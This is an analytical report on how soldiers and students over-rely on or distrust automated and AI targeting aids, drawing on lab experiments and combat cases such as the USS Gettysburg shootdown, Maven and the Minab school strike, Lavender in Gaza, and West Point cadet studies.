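At 80% the odds are 4 to 1 that the target is an enemy, so the soldier should fire unless the target's appearance favours a friend by more than 4 to 1. At 50% the odds are even, and the soldier should go by appearance alone. If killing a friend is worse than letting an enemy go, as most armies would say, the soldier should require higher odds before firing.

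Response bias is a person's readiness to shoot at a given level of evidence. Wang and colleagues measured how it changed when people used an identification aid, and used the change to measure reliance. This is better than asking people whether they trust the aid, because it compares what they did with what the odds justified. The researchers tested 24 people with aids of different reliability and told half of them the reliability figures. The response bias of those who knew the figures followed the aid's reliability more closely.

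This is the best evidence that disclosure works, but commanders would have to give soldiers a figure for the place they are going to and keep revising it. A unit that learned before a patrol that 80% of unknowns are enemies would be dangerously ready to fire in a village where the true share was 50%.

An aid can also report a confidence level with each judgement. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, gave 41 people advice on detecting targets, and varied the aid's reported confidence and whether it was presented as an expert or a novice. People were more willing to comply with an expert aid that reported high confidence. This is useful if the reported confidence roughly matches the aid's accuracy, but harmful when the aid reports high confidence in a wrong judgement.

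### Training people on the aid's mistakes

The simplest form of training is a warning. In Skitka's experiment with 144 students, some were told that they could check the aid's directives and others that they must. Another group was taught about the two kinds of error people make with such aids and how to avoid them. This group followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students told only that they could check and 3.31 for those told that they must. Adding the word "Verify" to every on-screen directive had no effect.

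The warning had some effect, but students who had just heard about automation bias still obeyed over 40% of the wrong directives. None of the briefings reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, perhaps because there was no directive to prompt them to check.

Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students on the life-support simulation, with an aid that raised an alarm and diagnosed the fault, and analysed the results of 23. All were told that the aid could fail. For half, it also failed during practice, giving no alarm for two of ten faults, and an experimenter told them how many faults they had detected. Everyone then supervised the system for 100 minutes. The aid worked correctly until the tenth fault, when it gave no alarm.

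Only 18% of the students who had practised with misses overlooked that fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard a warning. When the aid missed another fault later, the figures were 18% and 22%, so after experiencing a single miss on the job, the second group did almost as well as the first. Operators can safely learn this way in a simulator, but on a warship the first miss may be a missile that hits the ship.

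The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students followed it, whichever training they had received. Learning that the aid could miss a problem had not made them doubt its diagnoses.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) did the reverse in another experiment with 24 participants, letting trainees see wrong diagnoses. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, though some still followed a false one. However, Bahner and colleagues reported that seeing wrong diagnoses did not make people watch more closely while the aid was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. One bad experience therefore need not ruin trust in the whole system, which is good for calibration, but training takes longer. A Patriot crew that has practised with false missiles will probably get better at checking missile symbols. To learn to search an empty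 screen, it would need other exercises in which the radar or software misses something real.

#### How long the lesson lasts

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on the same kind of task. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The aid was then right every time until a final wrong diagnosis, which came after either half an hour or two hours. Overall, 4.5% of the students given the wrong first diagnosis followed the final wrong one, compared with 20.4% of the others.

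The combined figures hide a difference between the short and long sessions:

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | Early failure | No early failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses (half an hour) | 0 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses (two hours) | 2 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the half-hour sessions. After two hours the groups differed by one student. The protection may have worn off, or the difference may be due to chance, since the numbers are so small. Either way, the experiment is weak evidence for a lasting effect on the decision itself.

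Students who had seen the early failure kept checking more throughout the two-hour session. They looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust in the aid fell sharply after the failure and recovered slowly as the aid kept being right, but it never reached the other group's level. This lower trust did little harm here, since they took no longer, on average, to decide.

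Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that would have shown it was wrong. Four of those five seemed to have barely taken in what they saw. An instructor who only records that an operator opened a track's flight data therefore can't tell whether the operator took it in. Asking the operator afterwards what the track's speed was would be a better test.

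The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The experiments support this if "prevent" means "eliminate". But they also show that both a warning and a bad experience can reduce the bias, so the review does not justify a commander skipping the training.

### Students, frequent targets and no danger

Skitka's students dealt with 100 events in about 67 minutes, and the aid failed 12 times. Patriot batteries had nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days. A soldier who learns to watch for misses may wait months to use a lesson that a student can use within the hour. Bahner and colleagues trained and tested people on the aid in the same session, so their result doesn't show how often an army should repeat the training.

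Skitka's students also had fully reliable gauges to check against, so following the aid when the gauges contradicted it was clearly a mistake. The battery that shot down the Tornado had a failed IFF reply and no data link. Laboratory rates of over-reliance therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often such a crew could have known better.

Participants in these experiments faced no danger, and it is not obvious how danger would change the results. A soldier who fears hitting friendly forces might check more carefully than a student working for course credit, while one who believes a missile is seconds away might check less. Hay argues that civilian studies can't reproduce exhaustion, bad communications and sustained danger, and wants the Army to run its own experiments at its combat training centres.

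Using students is probably a smaller problem than it looks. The 2010 review found automation bias in experts as well as novices. In one study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than less experienced ones to miss events the automation had not announced. Direct comparisons between soldiers and students are hard to interpret. *Leading the Convoy* compared how 126 students and 29 members of special operations forces chose a convoy route using human and automated advice. The students' average age was 19 and the soldiers' was 38, so any difference between the groups could come from age or from military experience.

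Studies of newer aids already support some of these findings. Wrong advice from AI has lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, much as wrong icing advice misled pilots. The evidence on remedies is mixed. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) reports that people benefited when an automated aid was more transparent, but feedback designed to calibrate their trust did not improve their decisions about when to use its advice.

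## How operators have used AI targeting tools in combat since 2022

Outsiders rarely know when a soldier in combat has followed an AI tool's bad advice, whereas experimenters know because they plant the errors themselves. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) reviewed American, Ukrainian and Israeli systems in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* and warned that, without privileged access, it is hard to tell what part the software played in a particular attack.

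The best evidence is an official investigation with access to witnesses and equipment, provided the armed force publishes enough of it for others to check. Testimony from a named witness is next best, because others can question it. Anonymous testimony may be the only way to learn about secret work, but readers can't judge what the speaker saw or wants. An official denial without data is weak evidence, though a specific one can correct a mistake. By this standard, the public has better evidence about a 2024 accident at sea than about AI targeting in Gaza.

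| Case | Best public evidence | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | A Navy investigation, partly censored | The crew wrongly believed its identification systems were working |
| Minab school strike, 2026 | Unnamed officials describing an unreleased inquiry | Some staff expected software to catch outdated intelligence |
| Drones in Ukraine | Statements from drone companies | Firms don't leave the final strike to automation |
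| Lavender in Gaza | Unnamed Israeli officers, whom the army contradicts | Officers approved targets in seconds |

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Late on 21 December 2024, GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected safely. The other missed a second jet by about 100 feet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg carries Aegis, the combat system that USS Vincennes used in 1988. Aegis is older automation rather than newer AI, but the Navy's inquiry gives an unusually full account of a crew that misjudged which of its systems were working.

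Several of the crew's sources of information were unreliable. Air Force Times (2025) reported that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share data, had failed for about three hours that evening. It was working again before the shooting, but Link 16 and the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had both been having problems for weeks. As the jets returned, the ship's IFF malfunctioned, a helicopter landing reduced its radar coverage, and the radar on an early-warning aircraft developed a fault. A new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. Observers on Gettysburg thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed, so when two "unknown" tracks appeared, the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

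Investigators blamed distractions during the watch and an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. The crew relied too much on its equipment, but a general warning about automation would probably not have helped much. Suppose one track in five is hostile, hostile aircraft never reply to an IFF query, and a working system gets a reply from 95% of friendly aircraft. A track that doesn't reply is then about 83% likely to be hostile. If the system is broken and gets no replies at all, the probability stays at 20%. The track may look the same on the screen either way, so the operator has to know whether the system is working.

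The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little training with the rest of the strike group, the group's lack of cohesion, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. One official told investigators that the group had worked through a list of events without time to try another method when one failed. Hawley made much the same complaint about Patriot training before the 2006 software test.

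Gettysburg's crew also took no part in planning that night's strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. A crew expecting returning jets would have had reason to doubt that two unknown tracks were missiles, even with IFF not working.

Investigators judged the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy had already relieved the captain, Justin Hodges, in January 2025. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failure contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF fault and the $55 million the Navy later spent correcting Aegis deficiencies. Perhaps the investigators meant that the faults explained why the jets were unidentified but did not justify firing. More practice with the air wing would have addressed the decision, but the strike group still needed to repair the IFF.

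The crew may have had one more chance. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a Station HYPO blog post, claims that an operator on Gettysburg identified the jet from its radar emissions. He apparently reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer system. The post is much weaker evidence than the inquiry's findings. If it is true, the problem was the reverse of the one on Vincennes, where officers believed spoken reports over correct data on their consoles.

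For almost five minutes after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire.

### What Maven's operators do

Gettysburg's crew had to identify tracks that seemed to threaten the ship. Users of the Maven Smart System, by contrast, mostly work on targets for someone else to attack. The US company Palantir makes this decision-support system for the American armed forces. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), by Bloomberg journalists in the Los Angeles Times, describes this work. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs to give commanders one picture of an operation. Targeting staff, lawyers and commanders traditionally review the targets proposed from intelligence before a crew launches a weapon.

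The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes an exercise in Morocco. Dozens of people sat before a large screen in an operations centre hundreds of miles from the mock battlefield. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero said one decision took three minutes, when it might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target and ordered an artillery unit to strike.

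According to military and industry sources who spoke to CBS News, operators question Maven in plain English through Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. This lets them search far more intelligence than they could read. But Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors now often look plausible instead of obviously wrong. Operators have to check the underlying intelligence to catch these errors, which uses up some of the time the tool saved.

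It is less clear how much Claude contributed to choosing targets in the war. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Samaa TV reported in March that such models help identify points of interest but do not directly create military targets. These second-hand accounts may describe the same work, since a point of interest suggested by software could become a target once people approve it.

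Analysts also miss information when they work without such software. General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts to process it. If software can reliably find the important items in that backlog, refusing to use it would be under-reliance.

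Some service members are openly cautious about AI. An officer at the Moroccan exercise told CBS News that he would never be comfortable delegating his decisions to a computer. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, warned that troops must be "very careful" about using AI in lethal operations, Japan Today reported. But Skitka's flight experiment showed that people with cautious opinions can still over-rely on automation at work.

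### How much time for each target?

According to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, the Army teaches that one fire support coordination cell can execute about 13 or 14 targets a day. He says in AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* that American forces in the Iran war executed "more than 1,000 a day".

His own total of 13,000 in 38 days works out to about 342 a day, so it doesn't support that rate as an average. In a sworn declaration, he gave another count of 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or 500 a day. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, so the higher rate may describe the opening day or a few peak days.

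Stanley also compared a single cell with a whole campaign. At 13.5 targets a day each, about 25 cells could handle 342 targets and about 74 could handle 1,000, without any new software. His figures can't show how much faster AI made each cell without the number of cells working.

The time available for review depends on staffing, which the published figures leave out. One possible assumption comes from Kahn and colleagues, who describe the Army's 18th Airborne Corps using Maven with 20 people. It performed about as well as the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which needed more than 2,000 support staff. If 20 people each spend a 12-hour shift only on reviewing targets, they have 14,400 minutes of working time a day:

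time per target = people × minutes each person works ÷ targets.

A second assumption is that one person is on duty at all times to give final approval, which leaves 1,440 minutes a day to divide among the targets.

| Targets a day | Total staff time per target, 20 people on 12-hour shifts | Time per target, one approver always on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5, as taught for one cell | 17.8 hours | 1 hour 47 minutes |
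| 342, from Stanley's 38-day total | 42 minutes | 4 minutes 13 seconds |
| 500, from his sworn declaration | 29 minutes | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 1,000, his higher figure | 14 minutes | 1 minute 26 seconds |

These are not estimates of what happened in the war. Central Command may have had many more people working on targets, and its staff prepared the opening day's list before the first strike. With 2,000 reviewers, even 1,000 targets a day would leave 24 hours of staff time for each target.

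The approver would still have under a minute and a half, however. Hiring more analysts does not give that person more time unless commanders let others approve targets too. Dividing the earlier work among specialists also leaves each of them little time. If an intelligence analyst, an imagery specialist, a targeting officer and a lawyer have to share 14 minutes equally, each gets less than four.

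Replacing 2,000 people with 20 at the same output also cuts the human time per target by 99%. This is harmless if the lost time was spent moving information between systems, but much less so if it was spent looking at the target. An army could check which it has cut by measuring how many planted errors its staff catch before and after it adopts the software.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say some personnel knew within hours that American forces had hit the school.

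The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound. Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and new entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows play markings and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database for military targets. The Decoder, summarising an earlier Los Angeles Times report, adds that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

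The site was therefore entered into Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

Palantir responded that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but its answer is compatible with the officials' account. If Maven had no function for detecting outdated records, it would give no warning whether a record was current or outdated. Staff who took the lack of a warning as reassurance made an omission error even if the software worked as designed. Gettysburg's crew had similarly treated missing IFF replies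 as meaningful, although the broken system could not have received any.

A briefing on what Maven did not check might have corrected the staff's belief. It might not have saved the school, because the staff also needed time to check for themselves. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. Much of the work of preparing target lists took several minutes in Maven, compared with hours in past conflicts.

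In March, officials had given a different explanation. Samaa TV reported that those familiar with the inquiry thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a Washington Post story, also reported a probable intelligence error. Perhaps the officials meant only that the software had not malfunctioned. That would be compatible with the later account, since over-reliance is itself a human error. Or they may have changed their minds as the inquiry continued.

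A mistake like this could have happened without AI. Some of the American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder, and several human reviews had failed to correct the Minab building's label. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates.

Other checks might have caught the error. Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts, and no one from such a team reviewed the site. Commanders could also have asked for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

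Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered while the armed forces concentrated on counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Patriot officers' skill at tracking aircraft had similarly faded before 2003, so in both cases the people meant to catch the software's mistakes had become less able to do so.

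There is good evidence that outdated intelligence contributed to the strike, and several people involved in the inquiry say that the bad record passed through Maven. The claim that staff over-relied on Maven has weaker support because it comes from one set of anonymous interviews. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* repeats the claim but attributes it to Bloomberg, so it is not a second source. None of these accounts describes an AI misreading an image of the school or launching the attack by itself.

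The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its report. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers say that the officer in charge submitted an initial version in April and that Central Command has held it since. In October, sources told The Straits Times that senior officials planned to hold the report until at least after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. The most useful details for training would be what staff had learned about Maven's limits and whether anyone looked at a recent image before approving the target.

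Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function has already caught some anomalies. Staff now have more reason to expect a warning about a bad record, so they need to know how often the function misses bad records.

### Drone crews in Ukraine

In Ukraine, automation can also take over the last moments of a drone attack. Automatic target recognition picks out possible targets in the drone's video. Terminal guidance steers the drone towards a chosen target over the final stretch, so the attack can continue even if jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

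Military Times quoted Matviyuk as saying that automatic targeting lets Ukrainian drone firms capture "less than half of the targets, not more", because the targets are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that Military Times spoke to, including Aero Center, said it did not leave the final strike to automation, because of the risk of hitting something else.

Operators have used AI targeting tools selectively rather than distrusting them in general. Kahn and colleagues list three Ukrainian systems, Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, that gather battlefield data and use algorithms to make recommendations. An armed force could reasonably rely on software to share sightings while keeping a person in charge of the strike, because someone still has time to correct a wrong mark on a map.

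Whether the companies' caution is algorithm aversion depends on how accurate the software is compared with a person. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. If each object could be only one of two things and the errors were independent, the analyst would be right in about 78% of disagreements with the software, so overruling it would usually be the right decision. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%.

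These figures come from an American system and may be out of date, so they can't show how good any Ukrainian drone's software is. They also measure object recognition, which was apparently not the problem in Minab, where the fault was an old record of what the building was used for.

Jamming gives crews a reason to use terminal guidance even if they don't entirely trust it. If a pilot is about to lose contact, the drone may otherwise have nobody steering it, so guidance that hits less than half the time could still be better than manual control. A crew might therefore sensibly use terminal guidance on a heavily jammed front and leave it off where the radio link is good and civilians are nearby.

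Matviyuk blamed the poor results on camouflage rather than badly trained crews. But these statements about drone companies are weak evidence of how soldiers behave. They don't show how often crews at the front use, avoid or disable automatic targeting, or whether those who avoid it would have hit more targets with it. Mission logs that recorded the jamming, the setting the pilot chose and the result would be much better evidence.

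Under-reliance is also harder to see in attacks than in air defence. The navy will hold an inquiry if a missile hits a ship whose crew left its gun on stand-by. But when a drone pilot dismisses a correct recommendation, the enemy vehicle drives on and probably nobody investigates. Over-reliance will therefore be more common among known targeting disasters than among operators' everyday decisions.

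### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about over-reliance on military AI concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. A related system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One said that at one stage of the war he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person Lavender had marked was a man.

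According to the officers, Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people and had an error rate of about 10%. If that error rate held for all of them, up to about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target was male could catch very few of these errors, since most men in Gaza are not militants.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. This directly contradicts the officers, but the military did not publish records of how long the examinations took or how many recommendations analysts rejected.

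Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a later article by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

The threshold a commander sets can greatly affect how many people are wrongly approved as targets. In a hypothetical example, a system rates 1,000 people. With a strict threshold, it marks 100 of them, five wrongly. With a looser one, it marks 400, 80 wrongly. An officer who approves every name would wrongly approve 16 times as many people with the looser threshold, even though his own behavior hadn't changed. Teaching him about automation bias would help only if he had the time, information and authority to reject names.

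Both explanations could be partly true. Commanders might accept a 10% error rate and then tell officers to approve the results quickly, and some officers might also stop looking carefully because the system is usually right. To separate these causes, an investigator would need the orders, the time spent on each approval, and the shares of right and wrong recommendations that officers stopped. The allegations about Lavender are serious, but the available evidence consists of anonymous accounts and a general denial, which makes it a poor basis for judging how often operators trust AI too much.

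In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) argues that legal scholars too often assume officers will approve whatever an AI recommends. He and two colleagues found no sign of automation bias in their own experiment, though he treats that as a single limited study. He worries more about the number of targets. In his illustration, people working without AI might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year.

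Armies have often left lawful targets alone, partly because they couldn't find or attack them all. If software removes that limit, destruction could increase greatly even when every recommendation is accurate and every operator checks it properly. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical, and he leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software. One of his proposals would allow strikes that rely on such software to cause heavy civilian harm only when the target is especially valuable.

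## Experiments with soldiers and cadets, 2022 to 2026

Shereshevsky's experiment is one of a handful in which soldiers or future officers used a simulated targeting aid. Most found less over-reliance than the reports about Lavender suggest, and some researchers concluded that soldiers tend to distrust AI. The evidence for distrust is weaker than it looks, because to show that someone wrongly rejected advice, an experimenter has to know that the advice was right and that the person initially disagreed with it.

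### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could go by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

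Everyone began with five practice rounds, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds they had either 10 or 7 seconds, and something hid part or all of a feature. After answering, most received a recommendation and could keep their answer or change it. The recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst that supposedly either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The researchers randomly chose whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

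Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their view, complete beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts know when to question it.

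A rise from 20% to 25% is modest, though, and changing an answer is not always over-reliance, since it includes correcting a mistake on good advice. The participants who did badly in practice provide better evidence of the value of AI knowledge. When they changed an answer on the AI's advice, those with little AI background moved to the right answer about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70% of the time. Only 25 of some 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, too few to test the high-knowledge end of the curve properly.

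Skill at the task also affected reliance. Participants who got all five practice rounds wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. This is sensible if the aid is good, since less skilled people have more to gain from help. The average participant got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing.

Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but they found a large difference in their next study.

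### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. All the cadets were taking a compulsory course in international relations, so they came from every field of study, but fewer than half of the 529 invited completed the survey.

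The main comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the correct answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, compared with 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but just as prone to algorithm aversion.

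The first conclusion holds up better than the second, because of what the percentages are percentages of. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved right or wrong advice from an AI. That gives an expected total of

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 trials.

The reported total is 516. The same sum for the public gives 1,560, against a reported 1,592. So the totals appear to include every easy trial with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Nobody can follow wrong advice in a trial where the advice is right, so each error should be divided by only about half of the total:

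| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Trials with wrong advice (estimated as half) | 258 | 796 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Share of wrong-advice trials | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Share of right-advice trials | 89% | 90% |

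After adjusting for AI background, trust in AI, practice score, age and sex, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets follow wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. These rates are about twice the original ones because the statistical model used only the trials with wrong advice, where the unadjusted rates were already about 8% and 18%. The confidence interval for the cadets is wide, from 4.4% to 12.1%, but it doesn't overlap with the public's, which runs from 15.0% to 21.3%.

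#### Did cadets really reject right advice?

Most of the 229 trials counted as rejections of right advice were probably ones in which a cadet had already answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI, and kept it. Rejecting right advice requires a wrong first answer, so 229 real rejections in about 258 trials would mean that the cadets' first answers were wrong at least 89% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, and the same cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right.

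If the cadets did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, only about 59 of the 258 trials began with a wrong answer that the AI tried to correct, so the cadets could have rejected correct advice at most about 59 times. They may have done worse under time pressure, which would raise the limit, but not to anywhere near 229. The study's appendix does not report how often correct advice contradicted a cadet's first answer, which would settle the question.

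Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer, but it also seems to count agreement as rejection. The nearly equal figures of 44.4% and 45.1% therefore don't show whether cadets and the public were equally averse to algorithms, or whether either group rejected right advice more often than it accepted wrong advice.

The cadets' behaviour also shouldn't be called under-reliance because the AI was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. A cadet who ignored it completely would have lost nothing on average. The cadets couldn't know this, and a cadet who dismissed an extensively tested system without thinking was showing a bad habit. But the experiment can't show how much that habit would reduce accuracy with an aid that was accurate enough to be worth following.

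#### Why the cadets followed less wrong advice

The cadets were much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the public sample. People who can identify the aircraft have less reason to change a right answer. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill, so some of the difference probably remained after the adjustment.

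The public's score is also suspiciously low for untimed rounds with clear pictures and a guide. Some people may have misunderstood the task or not tried. In trials with wrong advice, someone who clicked at random both times would start with the right answer half the time and then change it in half of those cases, so they would appear to follow the AI 25% of the time without having read its advice. If a fifth of the public sample did this, they would account for five of its 18 percentage points. Cadets may have paid more attention because the survey came from their course director.

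The cadets' responses to the descriptions of the adviser are better evidence of good judgement. An operator should care more about how well an adviser has been tested than about whether it is a machine, and the cadets apparently did. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether it was described as an AI or a human made almost no difference. The public sample changed their answers about equally often for tested and untested advisers, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

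The cadets also held more guarded views of AI than the public. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while in the public sample considerably more people agreed than disagreed. Yet the cadets were more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and much less likely to find it sinister.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching may explain the result, since every cadet learns about AI and practises making decisions with serious consequences. They say they can't prove this. They did not test the cadets before the teaching or compare them with similar cadets who went without it. West Point also selects its students, who may already have been more careful than other people their age when they arrived.

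One of the study's results counts against AI education as the explanation. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, the more knowledgeable ones should have followed wrong advice less often. Once the model controlled for group, however, AI background did not predict whether people followed wrong advice. A linear measure could miss a curved relationship like the one in the 2022 experiment, and 870 trials may be too few to detect a small effect.

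The public took their survey in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared, and the cadets took theirs in 2025. Kahn and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that recognising a wing shape doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI had probably not changed much. But they accept that some of the cadets' stronger AI background comes from wider exposure to AI tools since 2022. If the curve in the first experiment is right, three more years of exposure could have made civilians either more or less reliant on AI. The civilians also came from nine countries and were 43% male, while the cadets were at an American academy and 72% male. Comparing the cadets with American students of the same age, tested in the same month, would have removed several of these doubts.

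A fairer test of the training would randomly assign some cadets to take the AI course a term earlier than others, then test everyone before the second group starts. It should also include an aid that sometimes gives no advice. In the aircraft task, people always received advice when they had a chance to revise their answer, so the task could not detect omission errors, the kind some Central Command staff reportedly made over the school in Minab.

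### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

The largest military experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July. Shereshevsky ran it with Ryan Shandler, who studies cybersecurity, and the political scientist Michael Gross. Its abstract, which the security writer Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision-support system and asked participants to decide on proposed strikes.

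Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared in the second experiment, where participants received more detail about the intelligence. According to a reader's summary beneath Schneier's post, the added detail was three pieces of source data for each strike. The abstract and Shereshevsky's account give the direction of these effects but not their size, so they don't show how many decisions the preference for human sources would change.

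The researchers call this algorithm aversion and see no automation bias, but both descriptions depend on comparing one source with another. The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, also presents the question as a comparison of whether people would defer more to intelligence from an AI or from human analysts.

An officer can prefer human sources and still over-rely on AI. Suppose officers approve 80% of the strikes proposed by people and 70% of those proposed by the AI, but only half of the strikes from each source are justified. The officers trust people more, yet at least 20 of every 70 AI strikes they approve are unjustified. To find automation bias in the sense of accepting wrong advice, the researchers would have to know which strikes were unjustified.

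The same gap in knowledge makes it hard to call the lower approval rate a mistake. Wing shapes determine the correct answer in the aircraft task, but whether a strike is justified depends on who is in the building, how important that person is and how much civilian harm the law and the commander allow, so two careful officers could disagree. If the AI's recommendations really were less reliable than those of human analysts, approving fewer of them would be good judgement.

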